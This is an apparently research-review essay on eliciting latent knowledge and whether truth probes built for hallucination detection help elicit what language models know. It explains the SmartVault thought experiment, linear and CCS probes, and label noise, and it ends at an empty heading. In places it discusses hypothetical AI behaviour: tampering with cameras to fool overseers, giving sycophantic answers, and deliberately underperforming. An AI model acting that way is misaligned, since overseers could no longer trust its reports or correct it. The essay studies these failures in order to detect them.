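# Whether mainstream hallucination detection advances the eliciting-latent-knowledge agenda

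## Eliciting latent knowledge, hallucination detection and the probe both use

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about the world, even when its overseers cannot check the answer. An overseer is the person or system that judges the model's outputs and supplies the labels it learns from. Paul Christiano's research organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed the problem in 2021, thinking of future systems that understand far more than the people in charge of them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by the research group EleutherAI on its own ELK project, describes the worry that people have no sure way to recover information that only the system knows. Asking the system is unreliable because a language model learns to continue human text, and humans often write false things.

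Hallucination detection began with a more immediate problem. Language models produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, and users act on them. Researchers want to flag such statements, and since 2023 many have tried to do so with probes, which ELK researchers also use. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations (also called hidden states), the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text.

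### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* through the story of an AI that operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. At the core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted video scores best.

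Some of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks perfect and the diamond is gone. The people rating the video would approve. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they do not want to depend on them. Extra sensors may fail against a sophisticated enough plan, and the vault's owners would be in a race against their own security system.

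The predictor must already have worked out what happened, which gives them hope. It could not correctly forecast the picture from a tampered camera unless its calculations accounted for the tampering. This is roughly what "knows" means in this literature, and it does not require the model to be conscious or have intentions. The natural move is therefore to add a reporter, a second output on the same network. It shares the part of the network that works out what is going on, and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The overseers cannot train the reporter on hard scenes, because they would often mislabel them. They can train it on easy scenes, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly about the hard ones. This approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, trains on questions that overseers can answer and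 relies on the result for questions they cannot.

This training could produce two quite different reporters. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator locates the diamond and reports "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The other, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions, and reports what a person would conclude from them. A person judges the easy scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers there and fit the training data equally well. On the scene with the convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. With a human simulator, the search procedure would again favor tampering whenever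 it could fool a person.

Researchers disagree about how strong a solution to ask for. ARC wants one that works in the worst case. Its researchers test ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where the strategy yields a dishonest reporter. One such world is enough to reject the strategy, even if real networks are unlikely to work that way. Christiano and colleagues defend this strict standard by arguing that a method that works on current systems may fail soon after systems become superhuman in important areas, with little warning and little time to find another.

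They are much less demanding about the questions. The breaker scores only if the model understands the question, gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and knows that the answer is wrong. Borderline cases and deep philosophical puzzles do not count. This restricted target is called "narrow" ELK, and it suits the comparison with hallucination detection because detectors also deal mostly with concrete matters of fact.

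An average-case version of ELK requires a method that works on the networks and inputs people actually encounter, even if someone could imagine a network that defeats it. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post on AI systems that corrupt the measurements used to judge them, calls this "average-case narrow ELK". *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach. ARC framed ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem, but the paper treats it as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress. Experiments with probes can directly test only the average case. A good result therefore leaves the worst case open, though a method that fails on ordinary models fails by both standards.

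### Hallucination and the detection task

Definitions of "hallucination" vary. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses the word for outputs that are "incorrect, unsupported, or otherwise unreliable". Factual errors that nobody prompted or trained the model to make matter most for the comparison with ELK.

Better models have not made the problem go away. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's newest and strongest public model, at its highest effort setting. The figure needs some unpacking. It comes from a benchmark of hard factual questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. They instruct the model to answer only if it is confident and to abstain rather than get the answer wrong.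 A second model then grades each response. Asked for the heating value of coal coke in certain units, a model that replies "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it is not certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, and gave a partial answer or declined to answer on the remaining 16. The rate therefore measures guessing, and it varies widely between models. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%.

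A detector takes the model's behavior as given and tries to flag the bad answers. In the usual form of the task, as Mrykhin and Malykh describe it, each question x and model answer a has a label y, which is 1 if the answer is a hallucination and 0 if not. The detector must produce a score between 0 and 1 that predicts y. This is a correctness label, which marks the answer right or wrong based on an answer key, a search or a human judge. For TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they check whether the answer matches the text of the answer key.

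Several detectors use only the model's outputs. They average the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, ask the model whether the answer is true, or sample many answers and check whether they agree. Repeated sampling requires running the model many times, and word probabilities partly reflect phrasing, since a model may split probability between two wordings of the same correct answer. A probe could avoid both problems. It reads activations that the model computes anyway and adds almost no computation.

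### How a probe works

To fit a probe, a researcher starts with labelled texts, such as simple statements marked true or false, or a model's own answers marked right or wrong. The researcher runs the model on each text and records the model's hidden state at one layer (one of its successive stages of computation) and one token (a word or piece of a word). The hidden state is a list of d numbers, which one can picture as a point in d-dimensional space. For GPT-J, an older open model, d is 4,096.

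The choice of layer and token matters a good deal. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose theirs by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that asked for a verdict on the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They copied hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each pushed the model's verdict from FALSE towards TRUE. One group of influential states was at the statement's last word and full stop, where the model could have gathered information about the whole sentence. For this model, they took their readings from the full stop at layer 15. Hallucination researchers more often try every layer and keep the one that does best on a separate set of examples. Mrykhin and Malykh typically found the 25th layer best in the 36-layer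 Qwen3-8B.

Next comes the fit. A linear probe has a weight vector w, one weight for each of the d numbers, and usually a constant b. Logistic regression, the commonest way to choose them, turns a hidden state h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b so as to minimize the average, over all the labelled examples, of the cross-entropy loss

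−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If the label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so the procedure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Training changes only the probe, not the language model.

Marks and Tegmark also use a method that needs no optimization. Average the hidden states of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false ones to get μ⁻, and subtract:

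θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p = σ(θ · h).

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A new statement at (2.5, 4) lies (0.5, 3) away from the midpoint between the two averages. Its score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe classifies it as probably true.

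The two methods can find different directions. If some other feature of the text, such as its topic, lies along a direction that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its weight vector to cancel the interference. That can help it classify examples like those it was trained on, but the vector no longer points along truth. The difference of means does not tilt, though Marks and Tegmark give a second version that does, by multiplying θ by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, for use on examples of the same kind as the training data. In their tests, the difference of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and the directions it found had more influence on the model's outputs when they intervened along them. This should matter to someone who wants to know what the model represents, but may not matter to someone who only wants to detect errors.

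If a flat boundary separates true from false statements in activation space, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) and much other work call the direction perpendicular to it the "truth direction". However, a probe picks up whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may include features other than truth. For instance, true statements are often also more probable. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this with negated sentences, where the relation reverses. After "The city of Paris is not in", their largest model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false.

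To use the finished probe, researchers run the model on a new text, take the hidden state from the same layer and position, and compute the score. They mostly grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

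AUROCs tend to be lower than that on real answers. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted a plain linear probe on 10,000 of Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers, and it reached 0.762 on 17,944 others. On medical exam questions with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figure was 0.514, hardly better than chance. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks answers, so it does not determine where to set the warning threshold or how many false alarms that threshold will produce. It also depends entirely on the labels. A high AUROC against an answer key shows that the score tracks the key, but not that it would track the truth where no key exists, which is what matters for ELK.

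### Contrast-consistent search

The methods so far need someone who knows the answers. Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that did not need human labels, because people make mistakes and cannot label questions they don't know the answers to. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

The method turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except that one ends with the answer "Yes" and the other with "No". The model processes both. One obvious difference between the two hidden states is the final word, which would let a probe tell them apart without any regard to truth. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same with the "No" states. A linear probe with a σ function then assigns a probability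 of being true to each text, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimize the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term, so the second term penalizes low confidence by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities toward 0.

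| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The last row is a useful baseline. A probe that ignores its input and always answers p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², or 5p² − 4p + 1, which is smallest at p = 0.4, so a probe can reach a loss of 0.2 without having found anything. Fabien Roger, who re-ran the method in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports that fitted CCS probes sometimes have a loss above 0.2 on held-out examples.

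To answer a new question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of this scale means "true". Swapping the values in the first row, so that p⁺ is 0.1 and p⁻ is 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.01, so a probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right. To choose the direction, Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the test labels.

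CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across ten datasets and five models. Taking answers from the models' output probabilities, adjusted for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression with full access to the labels, which Burns and colleagues treat as a ceiling, gave 83.7%. A probe trained without labels could therefore recover a good part of what the labels would have taught it, which was a surprise in 2022. Researchers have since disputed whether what CCS finds counts as knowledge, but the method remains in use, and Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) maintain *CCS-Lib*, software for comparing it with supervised probes.

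Training a probe without labels does not guarantee that it finds the direct translator. A sensible human also avoids believing both a statement and its negation, so a readout of what people think could satisfy the loss just as well. Burns acknowledged this in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits...*, an essay for alignment researchers. The CCS paper had not shown that the method could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. Burns guessed that the models of the time represented only something like what a human would say, and that a superhuman model might represent both that and its own beliefs. Burns hoped that such truth-like features would be few and that further consistency requirements could tell them apart.

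Most hallucination researchers instead fitted their probes to correctness labels. One view is that their work advanced ELK by giving alignment researchers reusable tools and sound ways of testing them. The opposing view is that it did not, because labels can cover only what overseers can check. This leaves out the case for which ARC posed the problem, where the model knows more than its overseers do.

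## Who knows the answer in each case, and why correct labels may not be enough

A model can give a false answer for several reasons, and only some of them resemble the case that ELK is about. The cases differ in whether the model knows the answer, whether the overseer knows it, and whether the model reports what it knows. A model that doesn't know the answer meets this last condition by expressing uncertainty.

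It is hardest to establish whether the model knows the answer. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs that together make a good case for it, including that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that the model performs better because of it. Experimenters usually rely on behavior instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question from a model acting as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and discards the question if the model's answer is wrong. If the model later gives a false answer while playing a character, the researchers can say that it contradicted something it knew. But this method only works if the researchers already have the right answer, so it cannot establish that a model knows something nobody else does.

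An overseer's knowledge depends on what they can observe and infer from it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that "latent" in ELK means hidden from the person asking, not necessarily from the AI. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In another of their examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser scans but only the drone can interpret them, so showing overseers everything the model sees may not be enough.

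| Example | Does the model know? | Does the overseer know? | Does the model say what it knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented citation | No | Yes, after a search | No, since it does not admit that it has no source |
| A popular misconception | Sometimes | Yes, with an expert's answer key | Not if it also represents the correct answer |
| A sycophantic answer | Usually, if it was right before the user objected | Yes, with an answer key, though the user does not | No |
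| Deliberate underperformance | Yes | Knows the answer, but not that the model could have given it | No |
| A tampered camera | Yes | No | Only if training produced the direct translator |
| A proof no reader can follow | Perhaps | No, unless a program can check it | Unclear |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. *MechELK* (2026) describes TruthfulQA, the best-known collection of misconceptions, as 817 questions in 38 categories where models trained on human text tend to produce falsehoods. A model that has read both a myth and its correction may represent the correct answer and still repeat the myth, or it may have absorbed the myth, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened.

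Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, raises a similar doubt. A model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects might still know the answer was correct, or the objection might have persuaded it. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal representation of whether a statement was true. In the paper's own dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers fitted a probe before the user's reply and left it unchanged afterwards. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. So a sycophantic answer is a clear case of unstated knowledge only if something inside the model still favors the original answer.

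With deliberate underperformance, the hidden fact is about the model rather than the world. An examiner can grade every answer correctly and still not know that the model was holding back. In the case of the proof, if someone writes it in a formal language, a proof checker can determine whether it is valid, and the overseer then knows the answer. Without a formal version, the model might have missed a gap, or it might represent the gap and still call the proof valid.

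In a typical hallucination benchmark, as with the invented citation, the researcher has the answer key, and the model usually gets a trivia question wrong because it does not know the answer. This is the reverse of ELK, where the model knows something the overseer does not. For each question, for example, *LUMOS* (2026) gives its correctness probe one correct answer, labelled 1, and one incorrect answer, labelled 0, taken from the model's own wrong answers where there are any. The people who supplied a detector's labels knew the answers, even though the people who eventually use it may well not.

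Honesty and truth can also differ when a model doesn't know the answer. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. They prove that the two notions coincide for agents with enough capability and information, but a hallucinating model often lacks one or both. When it is confidently wrong, a direct translator reports its mistaken belief, and the answer key counts that report as an error. If something else in the activations predicts these errors, such as a sign that the topic is obscure, fitting a probe to correctness labels will favor that signal over the model's belief. This is useful for catching errors, but it gives anyone trying to elicit beliefs a reason to doubt that correct labels will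 train the probe to report them.

### Why a perfect score may prove little

The case against counting this work as progress on ELK does not depend on models being ignorant. It would apply to a model that knew every answer, and it has four steps:

1. Researchers fit detectors on questions for which they have correct labels.
2. On those questions, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers, so they have the same loss.
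3. A benchmark made of such questions therefore gives them the same score.
4. The two give different answers only where the overseer is wrong, and there the benchmark has either no label or a wrong one.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions. An overseer labels all of them, getting the 800 easy ones right but 60 of the 200 hard ones wrong. One probe, a direct translator, always outputs the model's answer, and another, a human simulator, always outputs the overseer's.

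| Probe | Agrees with labels, easy questions | Agrees with labels, hard questions | Agrees with the truth, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 800 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Human simulator | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 140 of 200 |

Both probes score perfectly on easy questions, so a researcher can't tell them apart by testing on those. Adding the hard questions makes matters worse, because the researcher has only the overseer's labels to grade them. By those labels, the human simulator scores 100% on the hard questions and the direct translator scores 70%, but their true scores are 70% for the human simulator and 100% for the direct translator.

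Training on the hard questions would also select the wrong probe. If each probe assigns a probability of 0.99 to its answer, its cross-entropy loss is about 0.01 where it agrees with the label and 4.6 where it disagrees. The average loss over all 1,000 questions is 0.01 for the human simulator and 0.29 for the direct translator, so the fitting procedure would select the simulator. If the researcher trains on the easy questions alone, both probes have a loss of 0.01, and the labels provide no basis for choosing between them.

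Christiano and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 against the first strategy in their own ELK report, a baseline that tries to "generalize from easy questions to hard questions". Christiano had described the same strategy earlier, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, but had traditionally avoided it, largely for fear that the model would learn to say whatever a person would say. Fitting a hallucination probe applies this strategy to the narrower question of whether a given answer is correct. The objection still applies, because the ELK report finds that even a reporter that answers only one precise question can fail in the same way.

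To make the failure concrete, the report assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human simulator passes only the actions and the video to the human's net, so it loses anything else the predictor has inferred about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor has already made these inferences and translating them may be the most natural way to answer. They did not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator, only that it cannot guarantee an honest reporter when both have the same loss.

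Friedl and colleagues have since formalized the argument as theorems. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect others, which ones the agent observes and which determine its reward. An agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct could learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say, even if every label is right. The two predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

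One of their theorems covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that maximizes the training reward will imitate the evaluator. Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful because the agent cannot copy them. The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable agents may then produce one that imitates the evaluator.

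That second result depends mostly on the assumption that the training method is indifferent, meaning that it may output any agent that behaves well in training. If two goals reward the same behavior throughout training, it follows almost directly from this assumption that the method may output an agent with the wrong goal. Real methods are not indifferent, since they tend to find some solutions more easily than others. The theorem establishes that the risk exists, but the size of the risk depends on those tendencies, which could matter a great deal for a probe.

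### How far the argument reaches

TruthfulQA's answer key marks popular misconceptions as false, so a probe that reported popular belief would score badly on it. Hallucination researchers could fairly cite this as an advantage over labels from casual raters. Such labels exclude some human simulators, but not one that reports what a well-informed expert would say.

The ELK report considers a similar remedy. A person operates the vault, tries to fool people watching the video, and then supplies the labels, since the operator knows what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would now fail in training, but a reporter could still do well on the operator's examples by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person might have thought of. If humans could find 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera, the simulated observer checks all 100. This reporter fails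 only when the AI uses something outside human understanding, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory.

Christiano and colleagues then let AI assistants teach the overseers new science. This also helps, but they see no reason to expect that explaining things to people will keep pace with training. For example, an AI that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the differences between overseers. The model is trained under several standards of oversight and told which one applies, then asked in deployment for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Nobody can supply labels from that evaluator, so the method still relies on generalization beyond the labels.

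Better labels therefore extend supervision to more questions, but by definition they cannot cover those that even the best available overseer gets wrong. They may still provide most of what users need for today's hallucinations, because an expert with a search engine can check a great many of the facts people ask about.

The labels researchers use to fit their probes may also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that any systematic error gives the human simulator an advantage. If a reporter needs 10,000 examples, they suggest, one can tolerate error rates well below 1 in 10,000. They are fairly optimistic about achieving this by penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking any example with an unusually large influence on the result. Hallucination datasets often have cruder labels. A program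 that looks for the answer key's wording will mark some correct answers wrong because they are phrased differently, and a probe could learn to predict whether an answer matches that wording.

The claim that the two readouts have the same loss is easier to dispute when the readout is a linear probe. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that reasons on its own instead of looking at the predictor. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it has almost no ability to reason and could not watch a video and work out what a person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues see some advantage for the direct translator even among more powerful reporters. The translator only needs to find where each concept lies in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think and must run it for every question. Penalizing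 complexity or computation might therefore favor the translator.

Their counterexample to a complexity penalty is a very large predictor whose concepts are far from human ones. If it models the world in terms of low-level physics, a translator must build up from fields to atoms to molecules to rigid bodies before it can count the people in a room, and imitating a human may be simpler. This worry seems less serious for linear probes, because if the truth can't be read out linearly, a linear probe will do badly on easy questions too, and the researcher will notice.

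The more serious worry is that language models, because they learn to predict human text, may well already compute what a person would say about a question. A linear probe could read off that result as easily as it could read off the truth. Keeping the probe simple prevents it from simulating a person on its own, but it could still read the model's simulation.

There is some evidence that models distinguish whether a statement is true from whether somebody believed it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted one probe to plain true and false statements, and another to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they rejected. The two directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that a truth probe does not simply measure whether somebody once believed a statement. However, people today also reject those old beliefs, so a probe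 that reported what a modern reader would say could pass the same test. The paper adds that its truth probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of belief.

It is also hard to tell which kind of reporter one has by inspecting it after training. Some proposals in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest for ELK ideas relied on extra tasks that involve predicting people, which a human simulator should help with. ARC's *ELK prize results* objects that training could select an obfuscated simulator that does poorly on exactly those tasks, so the proposals would not reveal which reporter one had. A linear probe has much less capacity for such obfuscation, so the worst-case objection again applies more to ARC's reporter than to the tools that hallucination researchers use.

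All this makes an average-case solution look more attainable than a worst-case one. A reviewer commenting under Burns's essay roughly agrees. The reviewer thinks average-case ELK is worth studying empirically and that how well linear directions match truth is a quantitative question, but doubts that simple probes will solve the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with little warning, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They argue that reporters that do well in training and fail later probably fail by agreeing with humans, so one report of tampering should count for more than a majority reporting none. A team with several probes could try the same thing, but it would get more false alarms.

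But even an average-case solution requires knowing how probes behave on average where overseers are wrong. Finding this out takes conflict cases, which are examples where two candidate meanings of a probe's score predict different results. More benchmarks of the usual kind cannot show this, because both readouts pass them. Researchers can create conflict cases by hiding answers they know from the process that supplies the labels, as experiments on easy-to-hard generalization do.

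### Burns's case for doing without labels

Burns thought that alignment researchers should explore methods that do not need human labels because, other things being equal, these seemed more likely to keep working on superhuman models. Burns and colleagues describe how two common forms of training can go wrong. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce people's errors, and a model trained to give answers that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They expect the problem to grow as models take on more complex subjects, and think that scale alone will probably not fix it, because it comes from what the training rewards rather than from limits on the model's ability.

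In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, Burns extends the argument to a future model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes good enough to predict future news. Human evaluators could train it to say things the evaluators believe are true. If it then made only claims they could assess, much of its knowledge would go unused, and less careful developers might get ahead. If it also made claims they couldn't assess, they would sometimes reward false ones.

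Burns also argues that a supervised method's success in 2022 gave little evidence about models that outgrow their supervisors, because models were then at most about as capable as people and human feedback was more or less sufficient. For an unsupervised method, there is not necessarily any fundamental difference between questions that people can answer and questions that they cannot, so success on the first kind, which researchers can check, is some evidence that the method will work on the second. By Burns's strict standard, even a model's ordinary output does not count as unsupervised, since it mostly predicts what people would write.

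The CCS experiments gave some support for looking beyond a model's output. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting models to continue the pattern. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was evidently not just repeating the output. However, the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mostly from one model. The researchers also already had the answers to the questions they tested.

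Burns was candid about how much remained. Besides leaving open how to tell a model's beliefs from what a human would say, the CCS paper, by the essay's own account, did not show that:

- future models will represent truth in a simple way when people do not know the answer;
- existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense;
- the method can recover superhuman knowledge;
- it can detect lies by a model that is actively deceptive; or
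- it is ready for real applications, since it occasionally did no better than chance.

Burns describes a test, which Beth Barnes first proposed, for telling a model's beliefs from a human's. The test uses hard questions that the model can answer and people cannot. A feature that represents what a human would say should give answers near 50/50, while one that represents the model's own belief should give confident answers. But people do not always know when they are ignorant. Someone looking at the convincing fake diamond would be confident and wrong, so both features would give confident answers and the test could not distinguish them. Researchers would have to identify the right feature using questions on which people have no opinion, then trust it in the vault.

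The test also assumes that an unsupervised search finds only a few candidates. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) shows that the CCS loss does not ensure this. Any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words, can be written as 1 or 0. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The loss therefore cannot distinguish this probe from one that reports the truth.

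The proof shows that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can express them or that fitting will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by ending half of a set of movie review prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS and the other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

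A second experiment comes closer to the human simulator. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. For each review, it also gave Alice's opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The unsupervised probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. Real datasets rarely contain such an obvious distraction, and with a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion emphatically to get an equally clear result. Even so, the probes picked up a person's opinion without any labels to copy. In 2026, Anthropic similarly expected most unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods to share several weaknesses, and its tests included prominent features other than truth. Training without labels removes any advantage from copying an overseer's mistakes, but researchers still need a way to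 tell the model's own view from every other feature that fits.

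## What hallucination researchers built from truth probes

Most hallucination researchers accepted that they needed labels and concentrated on practical questions: where to get the labels, which tokens to read, how complicated a probe to fit, and how to use its score. Anyone who fits a probe to elicit a model's knowledge faces the same questions, so good answers could help with ELK even if nobody developed them for that purpose.

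### Labelling what the model writes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, set the pattern for this work. Despite its title, the paper was motivated by models stating false information in a confident tone. They had a model read true and false sentences on six topics, recorded its hidden states and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers, fitted at five depths of two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They always tested it on a topic missing from its training data. On test sets that were half true and half false, it labelled 71% to 83% of sentences correctly on average, depending on the model. The probability that the model assigned to a sentence was a less reliable guide to its truth, because it also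 depends on sentence length and word frequency.

Li and colleagues (2023) also used truth directions in inference-time intervention, a method that shifts a model's activations along these directions while it writes, to make its answers more truthful. For detection, the main difficulty was the labels.

Synthetic errors are the easiest to label, because a researcher who changes a detail in a true sentence knows that the result is false. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, by CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, tested whether probes fitted on such errors catch natural ones. Both kinds came from tasks in which a model works from a supplied text, such as summarizing a document. For the synthetic errors, the researchers ran the model over the altered text as if it were writing it. Probes fitted on the resulting hidden states generally failed on errors the model made on its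 own, and the signal also varied with the task.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, later measured a similar failure in a small test on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on ready-made right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. But when they used the difference between the mean activations for those right and wrong answers to score 817 answers the model had generated, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. One plausible reason is that when a model reads someone else's falsehood, its activations may register a conflict with what it would have written. That conflict may be absent when the model generates the falsehood itself.

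The alternative is to label the model's own output, which takes more work because somebody has to check it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, automated the checking. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and built LongFact++, a set about ten times larger that covers specialized topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. They told the model to give as many names, dates and numbers as possible, which led it to make some up. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out these details, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify.

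Obeso and colleagues call these details entities. They labelled entities instead of whole claims because an entity occupies specific tokens, so a detector can flag it as soon as the model writes it. This works better for invented citations than for false relations between real things, such as a claim that a real senator blocked a real treaty. For such relations, Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase.

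Labelling one answer cost about $0.70 and took 45 seconds. At that price, labelling the roughly 22,000 long answers in the training set would have cost about $15,000. Obeso and colleagues released the code and the labelled data so that others don't have to repeat the labelling.

A person who independently checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. In another test, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. These error rates are far above what Christiano and colleagues thought a reporter's training could tolerate.

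Some labeling errors are also predictable. Obeso and colleagues labeled a detail as hallucinated if Claude could not verify it, so a true fact that is absent from the web always gets the wrong label. A probe that fitted these labels perfectly would predict whether Claude could confirm a detail online. This is a modest real-life version of the human simulator, with Claude and a search engine in place of the human. The error matters little for catching invented citations, since a citation that nobody can find deserves a warning anyway.

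### Simple probes and their scores

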